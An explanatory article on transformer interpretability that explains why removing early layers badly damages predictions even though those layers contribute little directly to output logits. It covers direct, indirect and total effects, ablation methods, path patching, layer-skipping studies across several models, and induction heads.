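# Why removing early transformer layers does so much damage when they add little directly to the output

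## Direct, indirect and total effects in a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in a fixed vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. A transformer is a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers commonly measure how much a single layer matters to a prediction in two ways. They convert the layer's output directly into next-token scores, or they remove the layer, run the rest of the network without it, and measure how much the predicted token's score falls.

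An early layer's output, translated directly into token scores, hardly changes the score of the token the model predicts, yet removing the layer can wreck the prediction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Hydra Effect* for Chinchilla 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen and Falcon models that mix attention with other kinds of layer. Each component's direct effect had practically no correlation with the damage from removing it (−0.07 in Qwen, −0.005 in Falcon). If a layer adds little directly but the model still needs it, then either later layers do something important with its output or one of the two measurements is misleading.

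### The residual stream and the components that add to it

Every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and every one of these components computes a vector from the current stream and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on the consequence that the stream is simply a sum. At position $t$, after the last layer,

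$$x_t = e_t + \sum_i c_{i,t}$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding and $c_{i,t}$ is the output of component $i$ at that position.

The residual stream does no computing of its own, so what a component adds stays there until a later component adds something that cancels it. Different components' outputs can also stay separate, because a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or even tens of thousands. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into next-token scores, mostly involve a fairly small share of those dimensions. Most of the rest are free to carry information between layers. An early layer can therefore add a large vector that has almost no direct effect on any next-token score.

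An MLP takes the stream at one position and returns a vector for the same position. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns these products into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The queries and keys determine how much the head attends to each position, and the values determine what it copies from there.

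A later attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which includes the early component's output, so that output can affect the head in three ways. In query composition, it changes the query at the position where the head is collecting information. In key composition, it changes the key at a position the head might attend to. Both change the attention weights. In value composition, it changes the information the head moves, and the weights can stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads linked by value composition act much like one combined head, because moving information twice is still moving information. Changes to the attention pattern, through query or key composition, can't be described so simply.

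At the end the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. In the variant called RMSNorm the rescaling divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, $\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a bias. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that one can fold the centring, the gains and the bias into neighbouring matrices, so the division by $\sigma$ is the awkward part. Write $w$ for the direction that the unembedding and the gains together give to the correct next token. Its logit, the score before the model turns scores into probabilities, is then

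$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_t \cdot w}{\sigma(x_t)}$$

### Defining the three effects

Pick one component. Call its actual output $z$ and the output that an experimenter puts in its place $z'$. Let $m(z)$ stand for the outputs of all later components when they receive $z$, and $m(z')$ for their outputs when they receive $z'$ and recompute. The correct token's logit depends on the component and on everything after it, so write it as $Y(z, m)$. Then

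$$\text{total effect} = Y(z, m(z)) - Y(z', m(z'))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z, m(z)) - Y(z', m(z))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(z, m(z)) - Y(z, m(z'))$$

Ablation measures the total effect by replacing a component's output and letting later components respond to the change. The direct effect comes from making the same replacement while holding every later component's output at its original value. For the indirect effect, the component keeps its original output, while later components produce the outputs they would have produced after the replacement. Each effect is the model's original result minus its result after the change, so a helpful component has positive effects. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the signs.

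*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper by Judea Pearl that first appeared in 2001, gives the general definitions. A direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediators (the variables through which a cause acts) are held at fixed values. Indirect effects were harder to define because holding a variable fixed cannot block the direct route alone. Pearl defined them by leaving the cause unchanged and giving the mediators the values they would have taken had it changed. Researchers never observe this combination in a medical study, but they can produce it in a neural network with one more run of the program.

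Researchers use the term "indirect effect" differently. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models by editing the gender in a prompt and measuring how much of the resulting change in gender bias passed through a given neuron or attention head. There, the prompt is the cause and the neuron is the mediator, so a neuron's "indirect effect" is everything that follows when its activation changes. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause and would call the same quantity its total effect. The puzzle about early layers only makes sense in McGrath and colleagues' usage.

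### A worked example

Suppose an early component directly adds 0.1 to the correct token's logit. Its output also enters the query of a later head, raising that head's attention to the right token from 0.2 to 0.9. The head adds 4 times this attention weight to the logit, so the component and the head together contribute 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7.

| Early component's own output | Later head's attention | Logit from the two | Drop from 3.7 |
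|---|---|---|---|
| in place | 0.9 | 3.7 | none |
| removed | 0.9, kept at its original value | 3.6 | 0.1 (direct) |
| in place | 0.2, as if the component were gone | 0.9 | 2.8 (indirect) |
| removed | 0.2, recomputed | 0.8 | 2.9 (total) |

A ranking by direct effect would put the early component, with 0.1, near the bottom and the later head, with 3.6, near the top. But 2.8 of the head's 3.6 depends on the early component. Adding this to the early component's direct effect gives a total effect of 2.9, so the difference between its direct and total effects is neither a contradiction nor necessarily a measurement error.

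In this example 0.1 and 2.8 add up to 2.9 because the logit is the sum of the two contributions. In general the parts need not add up. If the outcome depends on the component and the mediator jointly, for example through their product, the direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is held. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) shows this for a statistical model with an interaction term, where the total effect can be split in more than one way. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) needs ten terms for a cause with only two mediators, neither of which acts on the other. In a transformer, the division by $\sigma$ is one source of interaction, and the softmax is another if the experimenter measures probabilities instead of logits. Effects along separate routes through later components may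 not add up either.

### Direct logit attribution and the normalisation scale

Researchers rarely compute a direct effect by rerunning the model with every later component frozen. They use direct logit attribution, which takes a component's output, divides it by the $\sigma$ from the original run and projects it onto the unembedding direction. For the right kind of ablation this gives exactly the direct effect, and the proof is short. Replace $z$ by $z'$ in the final sum, leave every other term alone and keep $\sigma$ where it was. Then

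$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{x_t \cdot w}{\sigma} - \frac{(x_t - z + z') \cdot w}{\sigma} = \frac{(z - z') \cdot w}{\sigma}$$

If $z'$ is zero, only $z \cdot w / \sigma$ remains, which is the direct logit attribution. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the term $z' \cdot w / \sigma$ also remains. McGrath and colleagues argue that this term is usually negligible, because an output from a well-chosen replacement prompt should not promote the correct token.

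*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) makes the same point algebraically. If we ignore normalisation, the logits are $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is what the rest of the network computes after it. The first term gives the direct effect and the second carries the indirect effect. Because $R(a)$ includes much that later layers would have written anyway, the indirect effect of an ablation is only the change in $R(a)$.

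Keeping $\sigma$ fixed introduces an error, because removing a component from the stream changes the stream's size, and with it the factor by which the model divides everything else. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error for every attention head of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, by comparing direct logit attribution with a direct effect that recomputes the normalisation. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as the algebra requires. An error of that size can easily change how heads rank, but it is unlikely to explain the whole puzzle, because being wrong by half would change 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.15, still far below 2.9. The 49% figure is an average over heads and does not cover MLPs.

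A layer whose total attribution is close to zero may still contain large terms that cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split logits into the signed contributions of single MLP units and single attention channels across eighteen models, and found that the contributions against the predicted token had a median size of seven times the net. Attribution and ablation also picked out different sets of units and channels in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Fifty-three carried ninety percent of a prediction by attribution, while thirteen were necessary for the prediction when tested by ablation.

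The unembedding provides the right coordinates for a vector that goes straight to the output, but they may be wrong for a vector that a later layer will use. When Oskin scored links between components in the middle of the network by passing the sender's output through the unembedding, the correlation with the receiver's side was −0.02. In the receiver's own coordinates, the correlation for the same links was +0.28, which is modest, but the unembedding result alone would have suggested that there were no links.

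### Why earlier positions have no direct effect

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model should predict "Rome". It computes the next-token scores from the residual stream at the last position, "in", which is the sum of that token's embedding and the vectors that components added at that position. An MLP's output at "Colosseum" isn't part of this sum, so its direct effect on the prediction is zero, however much it encodes about Roman landmarks. It can affect the prediction only through later attention heads, because MLPs, normalisation and unembedding all work on one position at a time. Heads can copy the information to "in", directly or through a position in between, or the MLP's output can change how much a head attends to "Colosseum".

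McGrath and colleagues draw this conclusion from the definition of a direct effect. It matters in practice because direct logit attribution for the next token measures outputs at one position, while an ablation may cover all of them. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, multiplies a component's output by zero at every token position and notes that this removes its effect on all later layers as well as its direct contribution. In a twenty-token prompt, such an ablation deletes twenty vectors, nineteen of which could not have directly affected the next token. An early layer that mainly processes tokens before the last one will therefore look useless by attribution but indispensable by ablation. This does not fully explain the gap between the two measures, since McGrath and colleagues still found it when they replaced outputs only at the final position.

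### What to put in the component's place

Ablation means replacing a component's output, and the measured effect depends on the replacement. Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets the output to a vector of zeros. This is often very disruptive because, unless layers were randomly dropped during training, the network was never trained with zeros there.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They got noisy results with zero ablation. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a kind of constant offset. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and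 keeps what is constant.

The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what the ablation tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because in sentences like the one about Mary and John a name occurs twice, and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that the grammar at each position stayed the same.

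Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and averages the effect over several such prompts. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. They consider this the most principled of the common ablation methods because every replacement is a vector the model really produces. The mean output over many prompts may be a vector that no prompt produces. Also, because later layers are non-linear, the effect of the mean output is not the mean of the individual effects.

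For an early layer, zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose the layer adds nearly the same large vector on every prompt, and later layers have adapted to that vector during training. Zero ablation would remove the vector and do great damage, even though the layer carries almost no information about the particular text. Mean ablation would keep the vector nearly intact and do almost no harm. A report that removing a layer does great damage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the layer's output.

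### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
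3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, overwrite the output of the chosen component with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute. The shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" is the component's total effect for this pair.

Both prompts are in English and about the location of a landmark, so the patch does not change these features and tests only the effect of those that differ.

Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one (noising, also called resample ablation) tests whether a component is necessary. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination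 and makes "Prize" more likely. Noising either one breaks the answer. Denoising the neuron restores it because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect. Denoising the head does not restore it because the corrupted prompt still lacks the word "Peace", so a researcher who used only denoising would miss the early head.

Both directions measure total effects and leave open how the effect reaches the output. Path patching narrows that down. Wang and colleagues choose a sender (an early head), a receiver (for instance the query of a later head) and two prompts, and then make four forward passes:

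1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Save what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, with the sender restored and the receiver set to the value saved in the third pass. Everything after the receiver recomputes, and the change in the logits is the effect of that one route.

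If we applied path patching to the worked example, using removal instead of a second prompt, patching from the early component into the later head's query would give an effect of 2.8. Patching from the same component into the final residual stream would give 0.1.

In the third pass, Wang and colleagues freeze the attention heads but recompute the MLPs, so the "direct" effect they report for a head on the logits includes any effect that passes through MLPs. The strict definition counts that part as indirect, because it requires every other component to keep its original output.

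Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Their smallest case has an early layer $f_0$ and a later layer $f_1$. The network computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, in which the input $x$ occurs four times, once for each route from input to output. Give every occurrence its own label:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

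Changing only $x_1$ tests the early layer's direct effect, and changing only $x_3$ tests its indirect effect through the later layer. The early layer appears twice in the formula, and direct logit attribution measures only its direct effect.

### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for the gap in early layers, and more than one may hold in the same model.

- Early heads may feed the queries and keys of later heads, so that without them later attention goes to the wrong tokens.
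- The first layers may turn bare tokens into representations of words and names on which nearly every later layer depends.
- In factual recall, early outputs at the subject of a sentence may matter because later MLPs at the same position use them to produce the facts that attention then carries to the last token.
- An early layer may create a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the stream at the first token, and many later heads may need it in order to park their attention there when they have nothing to copy.
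- Later components may compensate for the loss of a middle or late layer much better than for the loss of an early one, which would leave the early damage in plain view.
- Several heads, layers or directions may carry the same signal, in which case a component can look dispensable until the others are gone, like the dormant backups that *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) detects by removing the primary components first.
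- The measurements may be at fault, either because direct logit attribution misjudges what an early output is worth or because the ablation pushes the model into a state that no real text produces.

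## Layer-by-layer measurements in Chinchilla 7B, Llama 3.1 and later models

McGrath and colleagues measured both the direct and total effects of every layer in Chinchilla 7B. Most later experiments only remove or reorder layers, which shows where the damage is largest but usually not how much of it is direct.

### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B

The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements with the end cut off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each of 1,209 prompts, McGrath and colleagues took the token the model considered most likely and measured how much each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers contributed to its logit. They first subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that a layer that raised every token's logit equally would have a contribution of zero. They measured direct effects with direct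 logit attribution and total effects with resample ablation, both at the last token only.

The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, largely because later layers made up for part of the loss. But early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. At the very end of the network, only the direct effect was left, since few layers remained to pass anything on. Chinchilla therefore has two mismatches in opposite directions, which a single correlation between the two measures mixes together.

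The experiment changed the computation only at the last token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so this change could not alter what the model computed at "Honus Wagner". The damage must have come through later MLPs or attention heads at the last position. For the heads, the most likely route is the query, because the last token's key and value matter only to the extent that a head attends to that token.

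The replacement vectors came from real prompts, so they kept anything an early layer adds on every prompt. The damage must have come from losing something specific to the prompt, or from a clash between the inserted output and the rest of the stream. Such a clash may have occurred because the inserted vector encoded a different last word, for example. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and it covers one model and one kind of prompt.

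### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer changes what later layers add to the stream. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and they used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Write $h_l$ for the residual stream entering layer $l$. The layer's contribution, its attention and MLP outputs together, is then $h_{l+1} - h_l$. The procedure has three steps:

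1. Run the model on a prompt and save the stream at every layer.
2. Run it again but skip layer $s$, by setting $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$. Every later layer recomputes.
3. For each later layer $l$, compare its contributions in the two runs:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means the change has the same length as the original contribution. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens and prompts because some layers may do important work only rarely. The maximum makes the effects look larger than an average would, and one unusual token can determine the result.

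Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the current prediction, which Csordás and colleagues measured by how far the output probabilities moved. They conclude that the late layers mostly work independently of one another, each refining the prediction. In the terms of the previous section, a late layer's total effect is probably mostly direct, while much of an early layer's is indirect. This is an inference, because the experiment did not hold later layers fixed.

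A second version of the test removes the direct effect. Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped a layer there and at every token before it, and measured changes only at the tokens after it. Skipping the layer could therefore affect those later tokens only through attention. Skipping layers in the second half of the network barely changed the computations at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, and changed the predictions there much less than skipping layers in the first half did.

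In both versions the change propagates. If layer 50 behaves differently without layer 5, it may use layer 5's output itself, or it may be reacting to changes in the 44 layers between them. The local version of the test separates these cases. Let $f_l(h)$ be what layer $l$ adds when it receives the stream $h$, and let $c_s$ be the original contribution of layer $s$. The local effect is

$$\frac{\lVert f_l(h_l) - f_l(h_l - c_s) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(h_l) \rVert}$$

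Here layer $l$ receives the original stream with only one contribution removed, and later layers do not receive the resulting change in layer $l$'s output. This is close to path patching with a whole layer as the receiver and zero as the replacement.

The propagated test shows a broad difference between the two halves of the network, while the local test picks out particular pairs of layers, some of them far apart. For later tokens, few pairs are strong, and Csordás and colleagues interpret them as mechanisms like induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. An early layer's influence on so many later ones therefore probably passes largely through chains of layers, each changing the next one's input. If so, looking for one mediator per early layer may often be too simple.

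The difference between the halves also appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and was slightly weaker in the instruction-tuned 70B version.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried a cruder test on more models: four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Using a million tokens of text, they either deleted a layer at every position or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deleting a middle layer did little damage.

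The first layer was an exception. Deleting it or swapping it with the second layer ruined the predictions. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one, as one would expect if the later layers could no longer extract much information from the residual stream.

Swapping two layers tests how much they depend on their inputs, because both still run and add their outputs to the stream, and only what each receives changes. In the middle of the network, swapping did less harm than deleting, so neighbouring layers there can't depend very strongly on each other's output. When the first two layers are swapped, the second receives bare token embeddings and the first receives a stream that has already passed through another layer. The model breaks even though neither layer is missing. Either the second layer needs the first layer's output, or the first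 layer works only on bare embeddings, and both may well be true.

Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. They find this especially plausible for Pythia, which runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. But they inferred this mainly from the damage caused by removing the layer, and the damage would look much the same if later layers simply depended on the large vector that the first layer usually adds.

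How many layers count as "early" depends on the experiment. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer hardly raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The appendix compares this with a 2016 finding that the first layer was also exceptionally important in ResNets, image networks that likewise add each layer's output to a running sum. The perplexity result may understate the importance of the other layers, because ordinary text contains many easy tokens. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers found models robust on most tasks but fragile on mathematics, so they chose maths problems for their own tests.

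*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the conference version of the work by Lad and colleagues, reports that interventions do the most damage in the early and final layers. In the 2024 version, swapping the last two layers was catastrophic for Pythia, while GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. Damage at the end is easy to explain because those layers act directly on the scores.

### Early and late components in Falcon-H1 and Gemma-4

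*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* removed larger pieces from Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of the model's 36 blocks has an attention path and a parallel state-space path, which keeps a running summary of the text. The paper switched off all paths of one kind in the first, middle or last third of the network and left the MLPs on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks.

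| Removed | Where | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 40 |
| state-space paths | first third | 25.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 2 |
| state-space paths | middle third | 45.4 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 28 |
| state-space paths | last third | 53.8 | 67.6 | 48.5 | 16 |
| attention paths | first third | 27.8 | 24.4 | 44.2 | 4 |
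| attention paths | middle third | 44.1 | 55.5 | 41.2 | 0 |
| attention paths | last third | 55.3 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 26 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give a score of 25. Removing either kind of path from the first third of the network lowered the model's score nearly to that level, while removing it from the last third lowered the score by at most three points. But on HellaSwag and GSM8K, removing attention from the middle third hurt performance more than removing it from the first third, although the GSM8K scores after removal come from only 50 problems.

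The same experimenters removed six of the 24 layers at random from a second model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and repeated this five times. Perplexity was 7.6 in the intact model, averaged 350 in the trials that kept the first layer, and reached 204,370 in the one trial that removed it. On the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge, however, removing the first layer caused only the second-largest average drop in accuracy. Removing layer 15, an attention layer in the middle of the network, caused the largest.

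All these removals apply at every token, including the last, so the damage may include direct effects on the output. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, ran an ablation that excludes direct effects. It used Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer Google model that receives image patches as tokens in the same sequence as the text. Lee gave the model CT scans with a marked liver lesion and measured its loss on the correct description of the lesion's location. This loss rises as the model assigns that description a lower probability. Lee then set the outputs of three neighbouring MLPs to zero at the image tokens only. The image comes before the answer, so any damage must reach the answer through attention.

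| MLPs set to zero at image tokens | Loss | Examples that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.653 | |
| layers 4–6 | 1.274 | 80 of 80 |
| layers 10–12 | 0.735 | 58 of 80 |
| layers 19–21 | 0.697 | 49 of 80 |
| layers 28–30 | 0.608 | 23 of 80 |
| layers 40–42 | 1.030 | 80 of 80 |

When Lee removed three early MLPs that had no direct effect on the answer, the loss nearly doubled. An error in direct logit attribution could not produce this gap between the MLPs' direct effect and the damage from removing them. The same intervention did little in the middle of the network, and at layers 28–30 it slightly improved the average loss.

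The result for layers 40–42 does not fit so well with Llama, where most layers in the second half barely affected later tokens. In Gemma-4, late MLPs at the image tokens clearly mattered for the answer, though less than the early ones. Perhaps the two models differ, or images need more processing before a later token can use them. Lee's use of zero as the replacement may also have disturbed the remaining layers, whatever the MLPs had encoded. He tested one task with 80 examples on a model not trained for it, and he warns against generalising from the result.

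### The relative size of early outputs

Early layers may be sensitive simply because their outputs make up a larger share of the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that every attention layer and MLP normalises its input, so the outputs all have the same expected length at the start of training. The stream gets longer as these outputs accumulate, so each later output makes up a smaller share of it. Training could correct this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

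In the trained Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues found in eleven models that the absolute length of the MLP outputs peaked near the end. The two findings are consistent because the residual stream is also much longer by then.

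Relative length matters because later layers divide the stream by its size before they use it, which leaves them mainly with its direction. Suppose we remove an output $c$ that stands at a right angle to the rest of the stream, $r$. The stream then turns by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

If $c$ and $r$ both have length 1, removing $c$ turns the stream by 45 degrees. If later layers then add to the stream until the rest of it has length 50, and their outputs stay the same when $c$ is removed, the final stream turns by only about one degree. These lengths are invented, but they show how removing an early output could greatly change the next layer's input while having little direct effect on the final scores. In a real model, the next layer's output also changes and passes the error on to later layers, which fits the chains that the local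 and propagated tests suggest.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's contribution has nearly zero cosine similarity with the residual stream, so it is reasonable to treat the two as orthogonal at that layer. A few layers later, the contributions mostly reinforce the stream, and in the rest of the first half they tend to cancel it. They reinforce it again in the second half.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* gives this account some support. It compared how much each layer changed the stream, relative to the stream's length, with the accuracy lost when that layer or one of its paths was removed. The correlation was 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon-H1-0.5B, so relative change accounts for only 30% and 7% of the variation in accuracy loss between layers. It is still a better guide to the damage than the direct effect, which had no correlation with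 the damage in either model. The first layer of the Qwen model had a relative change of 1.98, against an average of about 0.5 for the others.

The size of a layer's output also doesn't show which later components need it, or what for. Removing a large output does no damage if it lies in directions that no later component uses, and even a small output can change where an attention head attends if it lies along that head's query. In Llama the relative contributions were steady across the first half, so size alone gives no reason for the first layer to stand out as it does in GPT-2 and Pythia. Size also doesn't explain why the middle attention layer in Qwen3.5 mattered more for question answering than the first layer, whose relative change was far larger.

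The damage also depends on the kind of token. When Lee zeroed the MLPs of layers 19–21 at the text tokens of his prompts, the loss rose to 1.331, compared with 0.697 at the image tokens, even though image patches make up most of each prompt. The outputs may be relatively larger at text tokens, or the model may need the information they encode. To test this, one could replace an early output with a random vector of the same length and at the same angle to the stream. If this did as much harm as zeroing the output, size would be enough to explain the damage. If not, we would have to ask what information the output carried.

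### Exceptions in Qwen 3 32B and protein models

In some networks, early layers do not strongly influence later ones. Csordás and colleagues found that in the 64-layer Qwen 3 32B, the early layers changed the stream less than the late ones and seemed to make little use of one another's outputs from earlier tokens. Information from earlier tokens began to come together only around layer 40, where a single layer brought in most of it. From that point on, all the earlier computations seemed to matter. An early output can apparently remain in the stream for dozens of layers before any layer uses it, so a test limited to the next few layers would miss its effect.

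Protein language models, which work on chains of amino acids instead of words, are a larger group of exceptions. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the skipping test to 26 of them from seven families. Two families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, predict the next amino acid from the preceding ones, as an ordinary language model does with words. The other five learn to fill in missing amino acids using the sequence on both sides, so they have no "future" tokens to measure. For these families, the researchers hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at randomly selected positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where the layer had still run.

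In most models, skipping an early layer changed later computations more than skipping a late one, much as in Llama. But all five families that fill in gaps also had a second region of weak effects among the early layers. This pattern was strongest in ESM3, a model trained on protein structure and function as well as sequence, where skipping a layer anywhere in the first half tended to change later layers only slightly.

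Siji and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the early layers in these models may refine features at each position separately, affecting other positions only at a later stage. The two next-token families follow the usual pattern on the same kind of data, so the protein data itself is unlikely to be the reason. The training objective is a more likely explanation, but the adapted test could also be responsible. It skips layers at scattered positions, so the model may recover the missing information from the intact positions on both sides.

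## How early heads steer later attention in induction and name prediction

The skipping and deletion experiments treat each layer as one block, so they show that later layers respond to an early layer's output but not what they use it for. Researchers have traced two behaviours, induction and the choice between two names in a sentence, to individual heads. In both, early heads matter because they determine where later heads attend. Most of these early heads act at positions from which they can't affect the prediction directly.

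### The two heads behind induction

When GPT-2 receives only the token "N", it predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". When it receives "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it becomes much more confident in "athan". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this as their example of induction. The text contained a token A followed by a token B, A has just appeared again, and the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues explained the behaviour with two heads in different layers:

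1. A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of B, it adds a vector to the stream that encodes "the token before this one was A".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the second A. This query matches the key at B, because that key now encodes "the token before this one was A". The head therefore attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B through its value and adds a vector that raises B's logit.

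The previous-token head's output is at the position of the earlier B, while the model makes its prediction at the second A, so the head's direct effect on that prediction is exactly zero. But if we replace the head's output with its output from another text, the key at B no longer matches the query, the induction head attends elsewhere, and B's logit falls.

### What the early head adds to the attention score

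A head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in which the head works, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised streams at the two positions. Split each stream into the early head's output $p$ and everything else, $r$. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, points out that the score then splits exactly into four terms:

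$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = (W_Q r_i)\cdot(W_K r_j) + \underbrace{(W_Q r_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)}_{\text{through the key}} + \underbrace{(W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K r_j)}_{\text{through the query}} + (W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)$$

The first term does not involve the early head. In induction, the early head supplies the second term, where $r_i$ includes the embedding of the second A and $p_j$ encodes that A came before B. The third term is query composition, which is central to the name task below. In the last term, the early head contributes to both the query and the key. Wang proves that, once normalised for the size of the matrices, this two-sided connection can't be stronger than either of the one-sided connections, so it is enough to measure the one-sided ones.

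A moderate change in a score can have a large effect on attention because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose an induction head can attend to 100 positions, all with a score of 0, and the key term raises the score at one of them to 6. Attention to that position rises from 1% to about 80%, since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $403/(403+99) \approx 0.80$. If the early head had raised the score at all 100 positions by 6, attention would not have changed, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. An early head can therefore steer attention only if its output differs between positions in a way that gives them different scores with the later head's query.

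### Testing the induction circuit path by path

The two-head explanation makes a definite claim about each input of the induction head, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. From the attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) They started with three hypotheses:

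- The value depends only on the embedding of the token the head attends to.
- The query depends only on the embedding of the current token.
- The key depends only on what comes through the previous-token head.

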